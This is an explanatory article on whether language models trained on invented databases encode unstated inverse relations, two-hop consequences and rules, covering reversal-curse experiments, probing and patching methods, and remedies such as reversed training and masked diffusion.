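# Whether models trained on synthetic knowledge encode implied facts and rules never stated

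## Stated facts, implied facts and rules in a synthetic database

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the words of a text, and in doing so it picks up many of the facts the text contains. These facts imply others that the text may never state. For example, "Ruth's husband is Paul" implies that Paul's wife is Ruth. It is not obvious whether a model trained on the stated fact also encodes the implied one, or whether a model trained on thousands of couples encodes the general rule linking husbands to wives. Researchers study both questions with synthetic databases, which describe small invented worlds whose facts follow rules the researchers chose.

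Whether models encode implied facts and rules matters to anyone who hopes to learn from a model by inspecting it. One proposal, "microscope AI", is to train a model on data about some domain and then study its internals to see what it learned. This may reveal something new if the model encodes consequences and rules as well as the sentences in its training text; otherwise, it only recovers what people could already read there.

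### Building a database with known rules

*Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (Kassner, Krojer and Schütze, 2020) describes an early testbed built from 5,000 entities and 500 relations, all of them meaningless strings. Each fact was a triple of subject, relation and object. Half of the relations obeyed a rule (for instance, that one relation always runs opposite to another), and the other half linked entities at random. A program generated premises and the conclusions that follow from them. The training text contained all the premises and 90% of the conclusions, and the remaining 10% of the conclusions formed the test set.

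In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) did the same with kinship. Their database has 1,000 families of ten people and eight relations, including husband, wife, brother and sister. The training text contains all 36 facts about each of 500 families, but omits the twelve about fathers and mothers for each of the other 500. The model is tested on these 6,000 omitted facts. Each sentence contains only two names and a relation ("Emily Scott Wall husband Julian Scott Wall"), and each family's sentences appear in 1,000 different orders.

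A stated fact, or atomic fact, is a triple that the training text states explicitly. An implied fact follows from stated facts by a rule of the database but does not appear in the text. A rule is a regularity that holds across the whole database, such as "if A is the husband of B, then B is the wife of A".

Researchers invent people and facts, such as a triple in which "Hoibalbali" cures a disease called "Blue Striped Axzazari", because it is hard to tell whether a model trained on ordinary text has inferred a real fact or memorised it. Kassner and colleagues tested two such models on countries and their capitals, asking about each pair in both directions. The more consistent model gave contradictory answers once and consistent answers 59 times. It may have learned the inverse relation, or it may have memorised both sentences, since a Google search returned 54,800 hits for "jakarta is the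 capital of indonesia" and 1,290 for "indonesia's capital is jakarta". Nobody can determine which explanation is right. Access to the training text would be of limited help because, according to *The Future of Facts* (2026), the prevalence of any one fact in a modern training corpus is hard to estimate even with full access.

Using real facts instead of invented ones gives researchers only partial control over what a model has seen. In *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, He, Wang and Wang (2024) took models already trained on general text and trained them further on 46 million facts from Wikidata, a public database. They made sure that the inverse facts in their test were absent from the Wikidata training set, but could not rule out that the models had seen them in earlier training. They did score the models before the Wikidata training as a baseline.

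When the facts are invented, the experimenter knows exactly what the text contains, so a model cannot answer a held-back question correctly by recall, though it can still guess. In Kim and colleagues' data, the members of each family share a surname, and a model that gets the family and the relation right but ignores the person has three candidates to pick from, so it scores one in three. If a model cannot name Paul as Ruth's husband, its failure to name Ruth as Paul's wife is not evidence about inference, so He and colleagues also test their models on the premises. The drawback of invented text is that it is far more uniform than real text. Kassner and colleagues point out that each of their corpora teaches a single rule and lacks the surrounding context that might make the rule easier to learn.

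### A family small enough to check by hand

Take a database with these stated facts:

- Ruth's husband is Paul.
- Paul's son is Karl.
- Paul's birth year is 1951.
- Nora's birth year is 1953.
- Ruth is younger than Paul.
- Ruth is older than Nora.

"Younger" and "older" compare birth years, in whole years. Several facts follow that are not on the list.

| Implied fact | Premises | Type |
|---|---|---|
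| Paul's wife is Ruth | Ruth's husband is Paul | inverse relation |
| Karl's father is Paul | Paul's son is Karl; Ruth's husband is Paul | inverse relation with a supporting fact |
| The birth year of Ruth's husband is 1951 | Ruth's husband is Paul; Paul's birth year is 1951 | two-hop consequence |
| Ruth's birth year is 1952 | both birth years and both comparisons | hidden value |

An inverse relation runs from the object back to the subject. "Husband" and "wife" are inverses of each other. "Son" has no single inverse, because "Paul's son is Karl" leaves open whether Paul is Karl's father or mother. The fact about Paul's marriage is also needed to establish that Paul is a man. Kim and colleagues give the same two premises as the way to infer their missing father facts.

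A two-hop consequence follows from chaining two stated facts. Here, the facts are that Ruth's husband is Paul and that Paul was born in 1951. Paul is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but doesn't appear in the question ("In what year was Ruth's husband born?"). In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) use the example of Barack, whose wife is Michelle, who was born in 1964. Some databases have a name for the chained relation, such as Kim and colleagues' database, where a father's wife is a mother.

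Only the four facts together determine Ruth's birth year. Either comparison alone leaves dozens of years possible, and no sentence in the text comes close to stating the answer.

In the database, a father's wife is always a mother, though this is false of many actual families. "Follows" therefore means "follows strictly, given the rules of this database". *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) defines entailment this way, as what one must accept after accepting certain other facts, and distinguishes it from statistical generalisation. Inferring "robins can fly" from "a robin is a bird" is a statistical generalisation, because most birds can fly but penguins cannot.

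### What the training text contains besides the premises

Experiments on implied facts differ in what help the text gives, and quite a few apparent contradictions between papers come from this difference.

In the simplest condition, the text states only premises. It names the husbands of Ruth and a thousand other women, but never states the relation in both directions for the same couple. A model trained from scratch on this text therefore has no way to learn that "wife" is the inverse of "husband". A model with earlier training may have already learned this, but it often still fails to retrieve a fact in the opposite direction from the one it was trained on, which is called the reversal curse.

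A database can also include a second couple, with the sentences "Nora's husband is Emil" and "Emil's wife is Nora". This couple is a worked example of the rule, because the text states both the premise and the conclusion but not the rule itself. Researchers can then test whether the model applies the pattern to Ruth and Paul. Kassner and colleagues test this condition, and so do Kim and colleagues, whose 500 complete families are all worked examples. Kim and colleagues report that a model can escape the reversal curse, but their model had the help of these examples, so the result is compatible with models failing when they have only the premises.

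The text might also state the rule in words, such as "If A's husband is B, then B's wife is A." *Leap-Of-Thought* (2020) distinguishes facts, which describe one entity, from rules, which describe a class ("Mammals have belly buttons"). Success at applying a stated rule is not evidence that a model extracts unwritten rules from facts, so experiments with stated rules fall outside the question.

*PhantomWiki* (2025) also generates fictional family trees, but it gives the model the articles at test time, so the model can look up the premises. In the experiments relevant here, the premises were in the training text, and the model sees only the question at test time.

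### Training a model and looking inside it

Most current language models train on next-token prediction. A token is a word or a piece of one. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the network's weights so as to raise the probability of the token that actually comes. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$ the quantity to minimise is

$$-\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

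Many of these targets are not determined by the text before them. For example, "Ruth's husband's" may be followed by "birth year" or "son". Controlled two-hop experiments often avoid this problem by training only on the final answer, so each sentence contributes just one term to the sum. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, warn that results from answer-only training may not hold for models trained on every token.

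Masked training hides a token anywhere in the sentence and has the model predict it from the words on both sides. Kassner and colleagues used BERT, which is trained this way. This matters for inverses because, when "Ruth" is hidden in "Ruth husband Paul", the model is trained to predict Ruth from Paul. A model trained only to predict the next token doesn't get that training from the same sentence.

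A model trained from scratch starts with random weights and has seen only the invented text. Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new text, so the experimenter has less control over what the model has learned, but the model already has a vocabulary and some information about geography. The fine-tuning text in *Connecting the Dots* (2024) contains only the distances from an unnamed "City 50337" to known cities, and the model can identify the city as Paris only because it already has information about where cities are. A design can also combine the two stages. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on invented kinship and then fine-tuned them on questions and answers, using only the people for whom the text gave both directions of the relationship.

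Nearly all this work uses a transformer, which is a stack of layers. At every token the model has an internal state, which is a list of numbers, and each layer revises that list with information from other tokens. The models of Kim and colleagues have twelve layers and 896 numbers in each state. An output layer turns the last state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Researchers have several ways to read a model's intermediate states. One is a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen property from them. Kim and colleagues take the state $s$ at the end of one person's name and the state $o$ at the end of another's, and test whether a simple formula can identify the pairs in relation $r$. One of their probes looks for a fixed shift, $s + v_r \approx o$, that is the same for every pair in the relation. Another computes a score $s^{\top} M_r\, o$, where $M_r$ is a table of numbers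 fitted for that relation. The score should be near 1 for true pairs and near 0 for false ones. They fit the probes on 125 families and test them on 125 others. Because a probe also learns from examples, its success can reflect its own training, so probing experiments need controls for this.

The logit lens, which requires no second model, applies the output layer to an intermediate state as if it were the final one and lists the highest-scoring tokens. For example, if the input is "Ruth, husband, birth year" and the top token for a middle-layer state at "husband" is "Paul", the model has probably looked up the bridge entity by that layer.

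Neither method shows that the model uses what the researcher can read. Activation patching tests that by intervention. Wang and colleagues, who call it causal tracing, proceed in three steps:

1. Run the model on the original question and record its states. For Ruth's husband's birth year, the answer is 1951.
2. Change one word so that the answer changes, and record the states again. With Nora in place of Ruth, and a stated birth year of 1948 for Emil, the answer is 1948.
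3. Rerun the original question, but overwrite one state with its counterpart from the changed run, and let the remaining layers finish.

If the answer is no longer 1951, that state affects it. The share of answers that change across many questions measures how strongly the state affects them.

### Four senses of "encode"

The claim that a model encodes the marriage of Paul to Ruth, where the text gives only Ruth's husband, could mean any of the following:

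- The model answers "Ruth" to a question about Paul's wife.
- A researcher can read the implied fact from the model's internal states.
- The model computes the fact from its premise, by a procedure that would work for other couples.
- The model can state the rule that connects husbands and wives.

Each of these can be true while the next is false. Start with a model that answers correctly. Its final state must yield "Ruth", trivially, but the states above the two names may show nothing to a given probe. The model that Kim and colleagues examined most closely for its success got over 98% of the missing parents right, yet the fixed-shift probe hovered around or below the one-in-three guessing level on average, while the $M_r$ probe exceeded 95% in the middle layers. A researcher who had tried only the shift would have found almost no structure. (These probe scores are for families whose facts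 were all in the training text, so they concern how the model represents kinship in general more than the missing facts themselves.)

Even if a probe finds "Ruth" in the state above Paul's name, the model may only have associated the two names because they appear together in a stated fact. It may have no rule for inferring a wife from a stated husband. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap between what can be read from a state and what affects the answer, using two-hop chains from the training text. The logit lens showed the bridge entity in a middle layer from early in training, but patching that state had very little effect on the answer. The model was most likely retrieving a stored answer directly from the whole question. The state came to have a substantial effect on the answer only during grokking, when a model begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

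Computing from the premises is also a matter of degree. Zhang and Chen distinguish a general composition, which recalls the bridge and then the second fact by the same computation for every entity, from solutions that depend on what the training chains contained, such as a second hop that works only for people who served as bridges there. Both fit the same training text. Zhu and colleagues score the implied facts about people in the text separately from the same inference about new names, with the premise supplied in the prompt. With a couple of thousand worked families, their models exceeded 95% on the implied facts and stayed near 0% on the new names. With far more families the pattern reversed. Sentence completions for new names became nearly perfect, and at 200,000 families the score on implied facts had dropped below 5%, so either score alone would have been badly misleading. Zhu and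 colleagues suggest that memories of so many people interfere with one another while the rule itself gets stronger.

Finally, a model may compute "Ruth" from "Paul" by a general procedure without being able to state the rule. The training text of Kim and colleagues contains names and kinship words but never the word "if". Models with more language can sometimes state a rule. In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned only on the inputs and outputs of hidden functions, and could then write definitions of some of them, but not all. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups this result with the finding that models can describe behaviour they were trained to show, and treats both as inferring a common pattern from scattered observations. Even so, a fine-tuned model can invert a hidden function or combine it with another without ever putting the function into words.

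## Inverse relations stated in one direction only

In the reversal curse, a model learns that Ruth's husband is Paul but cannot name Paul's wife. The problem became known in 2023, when two groups reported it within days of each other.

### The experiments of 2023

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to invent celebrities, each with a unique description, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They split the facts into three sets of 30. The first set always put the name before the description, and the second always put the description first. The third gave each fact in both orders, in separate documents, so that the models saw 30 examples of reversal. With 30 paraphrases of each fact in each order, the training text came to 3,600 short documents. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models of four sizes on it, from 350 million to 175 billion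 parameters, and then asked about the facts in new wordings. The largest model scored as follows.

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% is low partly because a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name.

Berglund and colleagues tested whether models had learned the inverse too weakly to give it as an answer. They compared the probability of the correct name, given the description, with that of a random name. In twelve fine-tuning runs they found no significant difference, and in eleven of them the random name had a slightly higher average probability. The reverse score also stayed near zero when they varied the training settings, enlarged the dataset from 3,000 to 40,000 documents and repeated the test on Llama-7b. GPT-4 easily reverses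 a fact when the prompt contains it, so the problem lies in what a model can recall from its weights.

GPT-4 shows a similar but milder gap on real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent 33% of the time. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in GPT-4's training text.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on synthetic biographies that always begin with the person's name, then asked for the name given other details. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which reused the data, reports that it covered 100,000 people and that training included questions and answers about half of them. The models were tested on the other half. Despite tens of thousands of worked examples,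 accuracy was close to zero, even on the easiest task, which supplied every detail and asked only for a first name. Some of the harder tasks have no unique answer, since two people can share a birth date, but a model that could search backwards would still score above zero. The exception was knowledge that the pretraining text had already given in reverse order.

The kinship models of Kim and colleagues recovered missing parents after training on 500 complete families, so Allen-Zhu and Li went too far in concluding that generative language models cannot do inverse search at all. Each person in those families appears in many facts, sometimes as subject and sometimes as object, while an invented celebrity in the name-first set appears only at the start of a sentence. The 2023 results still establish that worked examples about other people are not enough in databases as sparse as these.

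### Later models

The failure has persisted in newer models. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned three next-token models (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-3.5-4B) on facts stated in one direction. They included Qwen-3.5 to test whether a reasoning-oriented model would do better. On people and their descriptions, it answered 81% of the forward questions when trained in one order and 100% when trained in the other, but none of the reverse questions in either case. On parents and children, its reverse scores were 3% and 1%. The best reverse score for any of the three models was LLaMA's 15.9%, also on parents and children. That dataset came from Berglund and colleagues' work on real celebrities, so some of the answers may already have been in LLaMA's pretraining data.

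These models are small, and Jeon and colleagues capped answers at 32 tokens, which leaves almost no room for written reasoning. Size alone probably doesn't help, because Berglund and colleagues saw no improvement up to 175 billion parameters. It is less clear what a frontier model would do if it could first write out candidate names and check each one.

### Why next-token training leaves the reverse untouched

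The simplest possible language model is a table of scores, with a row and a column for every token. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the score of token $j$ as the successor of token $i$, and the model turns a row of scores into probabilities:

$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{e^{W_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{W_{ik}}}.$$

Suppose there are 1,000 tokens and all scores start at zero, so that every successor has probability 1/1000. The training text is "A B", and the loss is $-\log p(B \mid A)$. Each training step changes an entry in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that entry, which is

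$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{ik}} = \begin{cases} p(k \mid A) - \mathbf{1}[k = B] & \text{if } i = A, \\ 0 & \text{if } i \neq A. \end{cases}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[k=B]$ equals 1 when $k$ is B and 0 otherwise. In row A, the score of B goes up and every other score goes down, and the forward loss falls from $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ towards zero. Row B never changes, so after a million steps the probability of A after B is still exactly 1/1000 and the reverse loss about 6.9. Jeon and colleagues prove the same result for a one-layer attention model trained on two-token texts.

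Worked examples don't help in this model. Adding "C D" and "D C" to the text trains rows C and D but leaves row B unchanged. If a full stop follows B in the text, the reverse prediction gets worse, because training row B to predict the full stop lowers the probability of A below 1/1000.

Berglund and colleagues sketch the same explanation for large models. A gradient update on "A is B" changes what the model stores about A, so that it produces B when given A. They call the update "myopic" because it doesn't depend on whether someone will later ask for A given B.

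Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, treat this as one case of a wider problem. Probability theory requires that

$$p(A)\,p(B \mid A) = p(B)\,p(A \mid B),$$

since both sides are the probability of the pair. A network can fit the left side perfectly and be wrong about the right, because it computes the two from different weights. A text of $D$ tokens has $D!$ such factorisations, one for each order in which a model could predict the tokens, and next-token training fits only one. For ten tokens that is one out of 3,628,800. On this view the reversal curse is less a failure of logic than a failure to learn one distribution in more than one order.

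The equation also shows how someone could recover the inverse from a model that has learned only forward facts. To find Paul's wife, they could ask the model for the husband of every woman in the database and pick the woman for whom it answers "Paul". With 1,000 names, this takes 1,000 forward questions.

### What shared embeddings change

A real language model represents each token by a list of numbers, its embedding, rather than giving each token a separate row. All tokens go through the same weights, so training on one pair has some effect on every other pair. The model might therefore learn the inverse without being trained on it.

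Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, analyse a model in which the score of token $y$ after token $x$ is $x^{\top}\Theta\, y$. Here $x$ and $y$ are fixed random embeddings with $d$ numbers each and a length of about 1, and $\Theta$ is a shared table that training adjusts. Starting from $\Theta = 0$, a step on "A then B" adds mainly a multiple of $A B^{\top}$. The effect on the forward score is $A^{\top}(AB^{\top})B = |A|^2 |B|^2 \approx 1$ times that multiple. On the reverse score it is

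$$B^{\top}(AB^{\top})A = (A \cdot B)^2 \approx \frac{1}{d},$$

because two random embeddings are nearly at right angles. With $d = 896$, the width of Kim and colleagues' model, the reverse score gains about a thousandth of what the forward score gains.

Their theorem follows this through the whole of training, with worked examples for all the other pairs in the text:

$$\frac{L_{\text{rev}}(t)}{L_{\text{rev}}(0)} \;\geq\; \left(\frac{L(t)}{L(0)}\right)^{\varepsilon},$$

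where $L$ is the training loss, $L_{\text{rev}}$ is the loss on the missing inverse, and $\varepsilon$ can be as small as one likes if $d$ is large enough. Take $\varepsilon = 0.01$. By the time the training loss has fallen by a factor of 1,000, the reverse loss is still at least 93% of its starting value. Shared embeddings therefore turn "no effect" into "a negligible effect", as long as the embeddings stay nearly orthogonal.

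Zhu, Huang and colleagues also prove a version for a one-layer transformer on three-token sentences, in which the probability of the stated direction approaches 1 and that of the reverse never exceeds a uniform guess. But neither model can represent a rule about relations, because the first takes only a single token as input and the second predicts from the entity alone, regardless of the relation word between the two names. Neither can therefore learn that "husband" is the inverse of "wife", whatever the text contains.

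Only experiments can show that the failure extends to networks without this handicap. The same group trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both directions and 60 pairs in one direction. It fitted the training text almost perfectly but did no better than uniform guessing on the 60 missing inverses, averaged over ten runs. The model's scores for one entity given the other were large for every direction in the training text and close to zero for the missing ones, much as in the table of 1,000 tokens. Still, 140 pairs is a small number of worked examples, and each entity occurred in only one pair.

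### Whether the inverse is present but hard to retrieve

The tests described so far require the model to produce a name. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, also had the model choose from a list of names. They fine-tuned six chat models on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, leaving out the set that appears in both orders. They then asked for the name that fits a description, first as an open question and then with four options, where random guessing would score 25%.

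| Order in training | Open question | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 0.3–3.9% | 65–78% |
| Description first | 85–94% | 22–31% |

In the first row, the models seem to encode the inverse but cannot retrieve it. Lin and colleagues give roughly this interpretation, concluding that the models recognize a person and a description as equivalent and that the reversal curse is mainly difficulty recalling facts in reverse.

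The second row makes this hard to accept. If the models had stored an undirected link between name and description, the answer options would have helped just as much with the description-first facts, but they made performance far worse. Models that could name the composer of an invented symphony without options did no better than chance when choosing the name from four options.

One possible explanation for both rows is that the model starts from the names in the options and recalls what it knows about each. If training gave the name first, the model can recall from "Daphne Barrington" that she is "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", which matches the question. If training gave the description first, the model can't recall it from the name. Lin and colleagues tested this by asking four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before answering. When the question contained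 a description and the fact was name-first, 82% to 97% of the recalled facts had a name as subject. Even for facts that training had always given with the description first, the share was 71% to 89%. LLaMA2-13B, for example, wrongly recalled that Xavier Pendleton had composed Uriah Hawthorne's symphony, and then chose Pendleton. Written recall may not reflect what a model does when it answers immediately, but the accuracies had the same pattern with and without it, and an analysis of which tokens influence the answer inside the network also supported this explanation.

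The multiple-choice result is therefore better evidence that the model stores the forward fact, which it can recall from a name already in the prompt, than that it encodes the inverse. Choosing among the options amounts to the candidate search described above, with four names instead of 1,000. Berglund and colleagues' likelihood test supports this reading, since a stored inverse should have given the correct name at least a small advantage, and the test found none. Anyone with a complete list of names could find Paul's wife by testing each name on the model, but the inference would come from the search rather than from an inverse stored in the model.

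It is still odd that models given answer options don't recall the description-first fact from the question in the order they learned it, as they do when there are no options. Lin and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards names learned in pretraining, and several attempts to train it away had little success.

### Training on reversed text

The most direct remedy is to add text in the missing order. Golovneva and colleagues train a model on every document twice, once as written and once backwards. The model still predicts from left to right, so when "Ruth's husband is Paul" becomes something like "Paul is husband Ruth's", it has to predict Ruth after seeing Paul. They regard the reversed text as a second language, from which knowledge may carry over into ordinary English.

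How the text is reversed matters a great deal. Reversing it word by word turns "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" into "Pfeiffer Lee Mary", which is not the correct answer. A test of this used made-up entities, with all the forward facts and half of the backward ones in the training data. The table shows accuracy on the backward facts left out of training.

| Training | 2-word names | 3-word names | 5-word names |
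|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reversed by word | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Reversed, names kept intact | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Cutting the text into random segments and reversing their order works as well as finding the names, provided the segments can be at least as long as a name.

On the synthetic biographies, training on reversed text with names kept intact raised recovery of a person's full name from 0% to 99% when the question supplied all six details about the person. With only the birth date, the score stayed at zero. Golovneva and colleagues explain that the name comes after all the details in the reversed biography, so the model stores it jointly with them and can't retrieve it from a single detail. This strongly suggests that the model learns the inverse directly from the reversed text, since it can predict the name from the kind of context that preceded it there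 but fails when the context is different. A person who knew the whole biography could recall the name from any distinctive detail. The model's own contribution is to apply a fact learned from reversed text to a question in normal word order.

The gains at larger scale have been modest so far. Golovneva and colleagues pretrained a model with 1.4 billion parameters partly on reversed text, then asked it to name celebrities given their parents. It produced the correct name within ten attempts 10.4% of the time, compared with 3.9% for a model trained the standard way with the same amount of computation.

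### Masked diffusion

A masked diffusion model generates text by starting with blanks and filling them in any order. Like BERT, it is trained on text with hidden tokens, but the share hidden varies at random from none to all.

Varying the share of hidden tokens is important. BERT's training hides a fixed share, typically 15%, so it rarely hides the whole of a name that spans several tokens, and the model can infer the rest from the visible part. Kitouni and colleagues compared a fixed rate with one drawn at random, using made-up pairs of two-token entities. Accuracy in both directions was about 20% with the fixed rate and 100% with the random one. On a set of 10,000 biographies, models trained with the random rate also reached 68% at finding a person's full name from the birth date alone, where next-token training got 0%. The random rate sometimes hides nearly everything except the date,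 so the model practises predicting the name from the date.

Hiding Ruth in "Ruth husband Paul" trains the table's row for Paul. Jeon and colleagues point out that this doesn't fully explain why these models can reverse facts, because the blank is to the left of Paul in training but to the right in the question "Paul wife ___".

Their answer is that a transformer can keep what it knows about a pair separate from where the two tokens are. In a one-layer model, a visible token B at position $j$ contributes

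$$\alpha_{ij}\, W_{BA}$$

to the score of A at blank position $i$. The factor $W_{BA}$ is the strength of the link from B to A and doesn't depend on position. The attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ determines how much the blank draws on position $j$, and does depend on it. Training with the blank on the left increases $W_{BA}$, and the reverse question uses the same $W_{BA}$, as long as the blank still attends to Paul.

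This holds if position affects only attention, and the group tested this by changing how the model represents position. The training texts contained a lowercase letter followed later by its capital, along with filler symbols, and the test reversed the order of the two letters.

| Model (texts of 10 tokens) | Stated order | Reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Masked, position added to the token's embedding | 98.3% | 11.5% |
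| Masked, position rotates the attention vectors (RoPE) | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| Masked, position adds a constant to attention (ALiBi) | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Next-token | 99.8% | 0.0% |

The link transfers almost completely with ALiBi and hardly at all when position is mixed into the embedding. Their analysis predicts this ordering.

This experiment, though, involves no relation, only two letters that change places. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves open how a model learns which relation is the inverse of which. They also fine-tuned two large masked diffusion models on facts in one direction. LLaDA-8B, trained to name the child given the parent, scored 77% forward and 48% when asked for the parent. Dream-7B scored 62% and 50%, compared with 99% and 3% for Qwen-3.5. The diffusion models had presumably learned from ordinary text that "parent" and "child" are inverses. Whether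 a masked model can learn this from worked examples alone is a separate question. Training therefore teaches the link from Paul to Ruth directly, and the architecture makes it available in the other arrangement. The step from "husband" to "wife" is the one that counts as inference, and it draws on what the model already knew.

### The identity bridge

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) claim that a next-token model can learn the inverse without reversed training text. They add sentences that map each entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". It is surprising that this should help, since these sentences give no information about marriages.

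Their proof relies on a tendency of gradient descent. Many weight tables fit the training text, and in their one-layer model training favours one with a small nuclear norm, which is the sum of the table's singular values. For entries of a given overall size, it is smallest when all the rows are multiples of one another. A toy version with one couple shows the effect. Let the rows be the inputs Ruth and Paul, let the columns be the outputs Ruth and Paul, put a 1 wherever the text calls for a high score, and let $x$ be the unstated score of Ruth given Paul. Without and with the identity sentences, the tables are

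$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ x & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ x & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The nuclear norm of the first matrix is $1 + |x|$, which is smallest at $x = 0$, so the model learns no inverse. The norm of the second is $\sqrt{3 + x^2 + 2|1 - x|}$, which is 2.24 at $x = 0$ and reaches its minimum of 2.00 at $x = 1$, so filling in the inverse now gives the lower norm. The identity sentences also require the model to predict Ruth, which forward-only text never does.

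Ma and colleagues prove the corresponding result for two or more couples, and a one-layer model with ten pairs solved all the reversal tests. This is inference of a kind, since no training sentence links Paul to Ruth in that direction. However, both the proof and the experiment fix the embedding of "wife" as the exact negative of the embedding of "husband", which Ma and colleagues defend as an idealised version of what pretraining provides. The model is therefore given the rule connecting the two relations and infers only the instances.

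With a real language model the plain recipe failed. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on 100 invented couples, and with sentences like "The name of Alice is Alice" it never learned the reverse. Instead it came to answer about 60% of questions about Bob's wife with "Bob". The version that worked used these sentences:

- The name of Alice's husband is Bob (six copies).
- The wife of Alice's husband is Alice.
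- The name of Bob is Bob.

This model was right about 50% of the time when asked for the wife of Bob, compared with 0% after training on forward facts alone. Accuracy depended heavily on the strength of weight decay and on name length, falling from nearly 100% for one-token names to 10% for three-token names.

Ma and colleagues describe the added sentences as free of new information, which is doubtful for the second one. "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" is obvious only to someone who already knows that "wife" is the inverse of "husband". The sentence applies that rule to the same couple used in the test, with "Alice's husband" in place of Bob's name, so the text already states who the wife is. The model still has to connect the description with the name, which it does about half the time.

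### When "B is A" does not follow

All these remedies make it easier to infer "B is A" from "A is B", but that inference is sometimes wrong. Zhu, Huang and colleagues argue against a training loss that would treat both directions alike, since "John is tall" does not imply "tall is John". Similarly, Alice can like Bob without Bob liking Alice. Jeon and colleagues note that "A is B" and "B is A" are shorthand for a relation and its proper inverse, so a test that merely swaps the names may count a wrong answer as correct.

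Kitouni and colleagues tested whether models wrongly treat every link as symmetric, using chains of three entities in which A points to B and B points to C. A model should answer C when asked what B points to and A when asked what points to B, but a model that treats links as symmetric cannot tell which answer belongs to which question. Next-token training on text reversed with entities intact got 54% and 53% of the two questions right, and 44% of its answers were wrong reversals, although it had looked like a complete solution on simple pairs. Adding marker tokens around the reversed sequences to distinguish them from forward text raised both scores to 100%. Training with a random masking rate also reached 100%, without wrong reversals.

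## One-step rules learned from examples and applied too widely

Inversion is one of several rules for inferring one fact from another. To test whether a model can learn such a rule, researchers give it examples of the rule for some entities and withhold the conclusion for others. The table lists the one-step rules that Kassner and colleagues tested this way. A triple $(e, r, f)$ means that entity $e$ stands in relation $r$ to entity $f$, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are attributes such as "big".

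| Rule | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | $(e,r,a) \iff (e,s,a)$ | Birds can fly; birds are able to fly |
| Symmetry | $(e,r,f) \iff (f,r,e)$ | Barack married Michelle; Michelle married Barack |
| Inversion | $(e,r,f) \iff (f,s,e)$ | John loves soccer; soccer thrills John |
| Implication | $(e,r,a) \Rightarrow (e,s,b), (e,s,c), \dots$ | A dog is a mammal; a dog has hair and a neocortex |
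| Negation | $(e,r,a) \iff (e,\text{not } r,b)$, where $b$ is the opposite of $a$ | Jupiter is big; Jupiter is not small |

A symmetric relation is its own inverse. Implication runs in one direction only, so a rule that mammals have hair doesn't make everything with hair a mammal. Negation is stricter here than in English because every attribute in this database has exactly one opposite, so something that isn't small must be big.

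### How BERT did on withheld conclusions

Kassner and colleagues generated a separate text for each rule, with 800 instances for every relation or group of relations. They trained BERT from scratch on each text, then hid the object of each test fact and had the model rank the candidates. If a question had three correct answers, for example, the score was the share of the model's top three candidates that were correct.

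| Rule | Stated facts | Withheld conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | 99.95% | 98.28% |
| Symmetry | 99.97% | 98.40% |
| Inversion | 99.99% | 87.21% |
| Implication | 100.00% | 80.53% |
| Negation | 99.98% | 20.54% |
| Two-hop composition | 99.98% | 0.01% |

The model had memorised its premises almost perfectly, so forgetting doesn't explain the low scores. The high scores are far above chance, since a random guess among 5,000 entities is right 0.02% of the time. BERT's masked training makes it predict subjects as well as objects, so the 87% for inversion is less surprising than the reversal curse would suggest.

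Models trained on next-token prediction can also learn inversion from worked examples if the question keeps the names in their original order. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, the text states that A is the father of B, and the question is "Who is the son of A?" The model still recalls B from A and only has to connect "father" with "son". Their scores above 95% are for these questions, and accuracy dropped substantially when they reversed the order. Varied wording also raised accuracy. With 10,000 worked families, models completed 13.5% of inverse facts about new names when they saw one version of each family's paragraph, and 95% when they saw ten.

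BERT scores higher on implication than on negation because the same patterns recur more often in the implication corpus. That corpus is like a set of medical records in which hundreds of patients have flu and nearly all of them are listed with the same four symptoms, so "flu" and "cough" repeatedly appear together. For negation, BERT has to learn the opposite of each of 1,000 attributes, with far fewer examples per attribute. When Kassner and colleagues cut the number of attributes to 125, the negation score rose to 91%.

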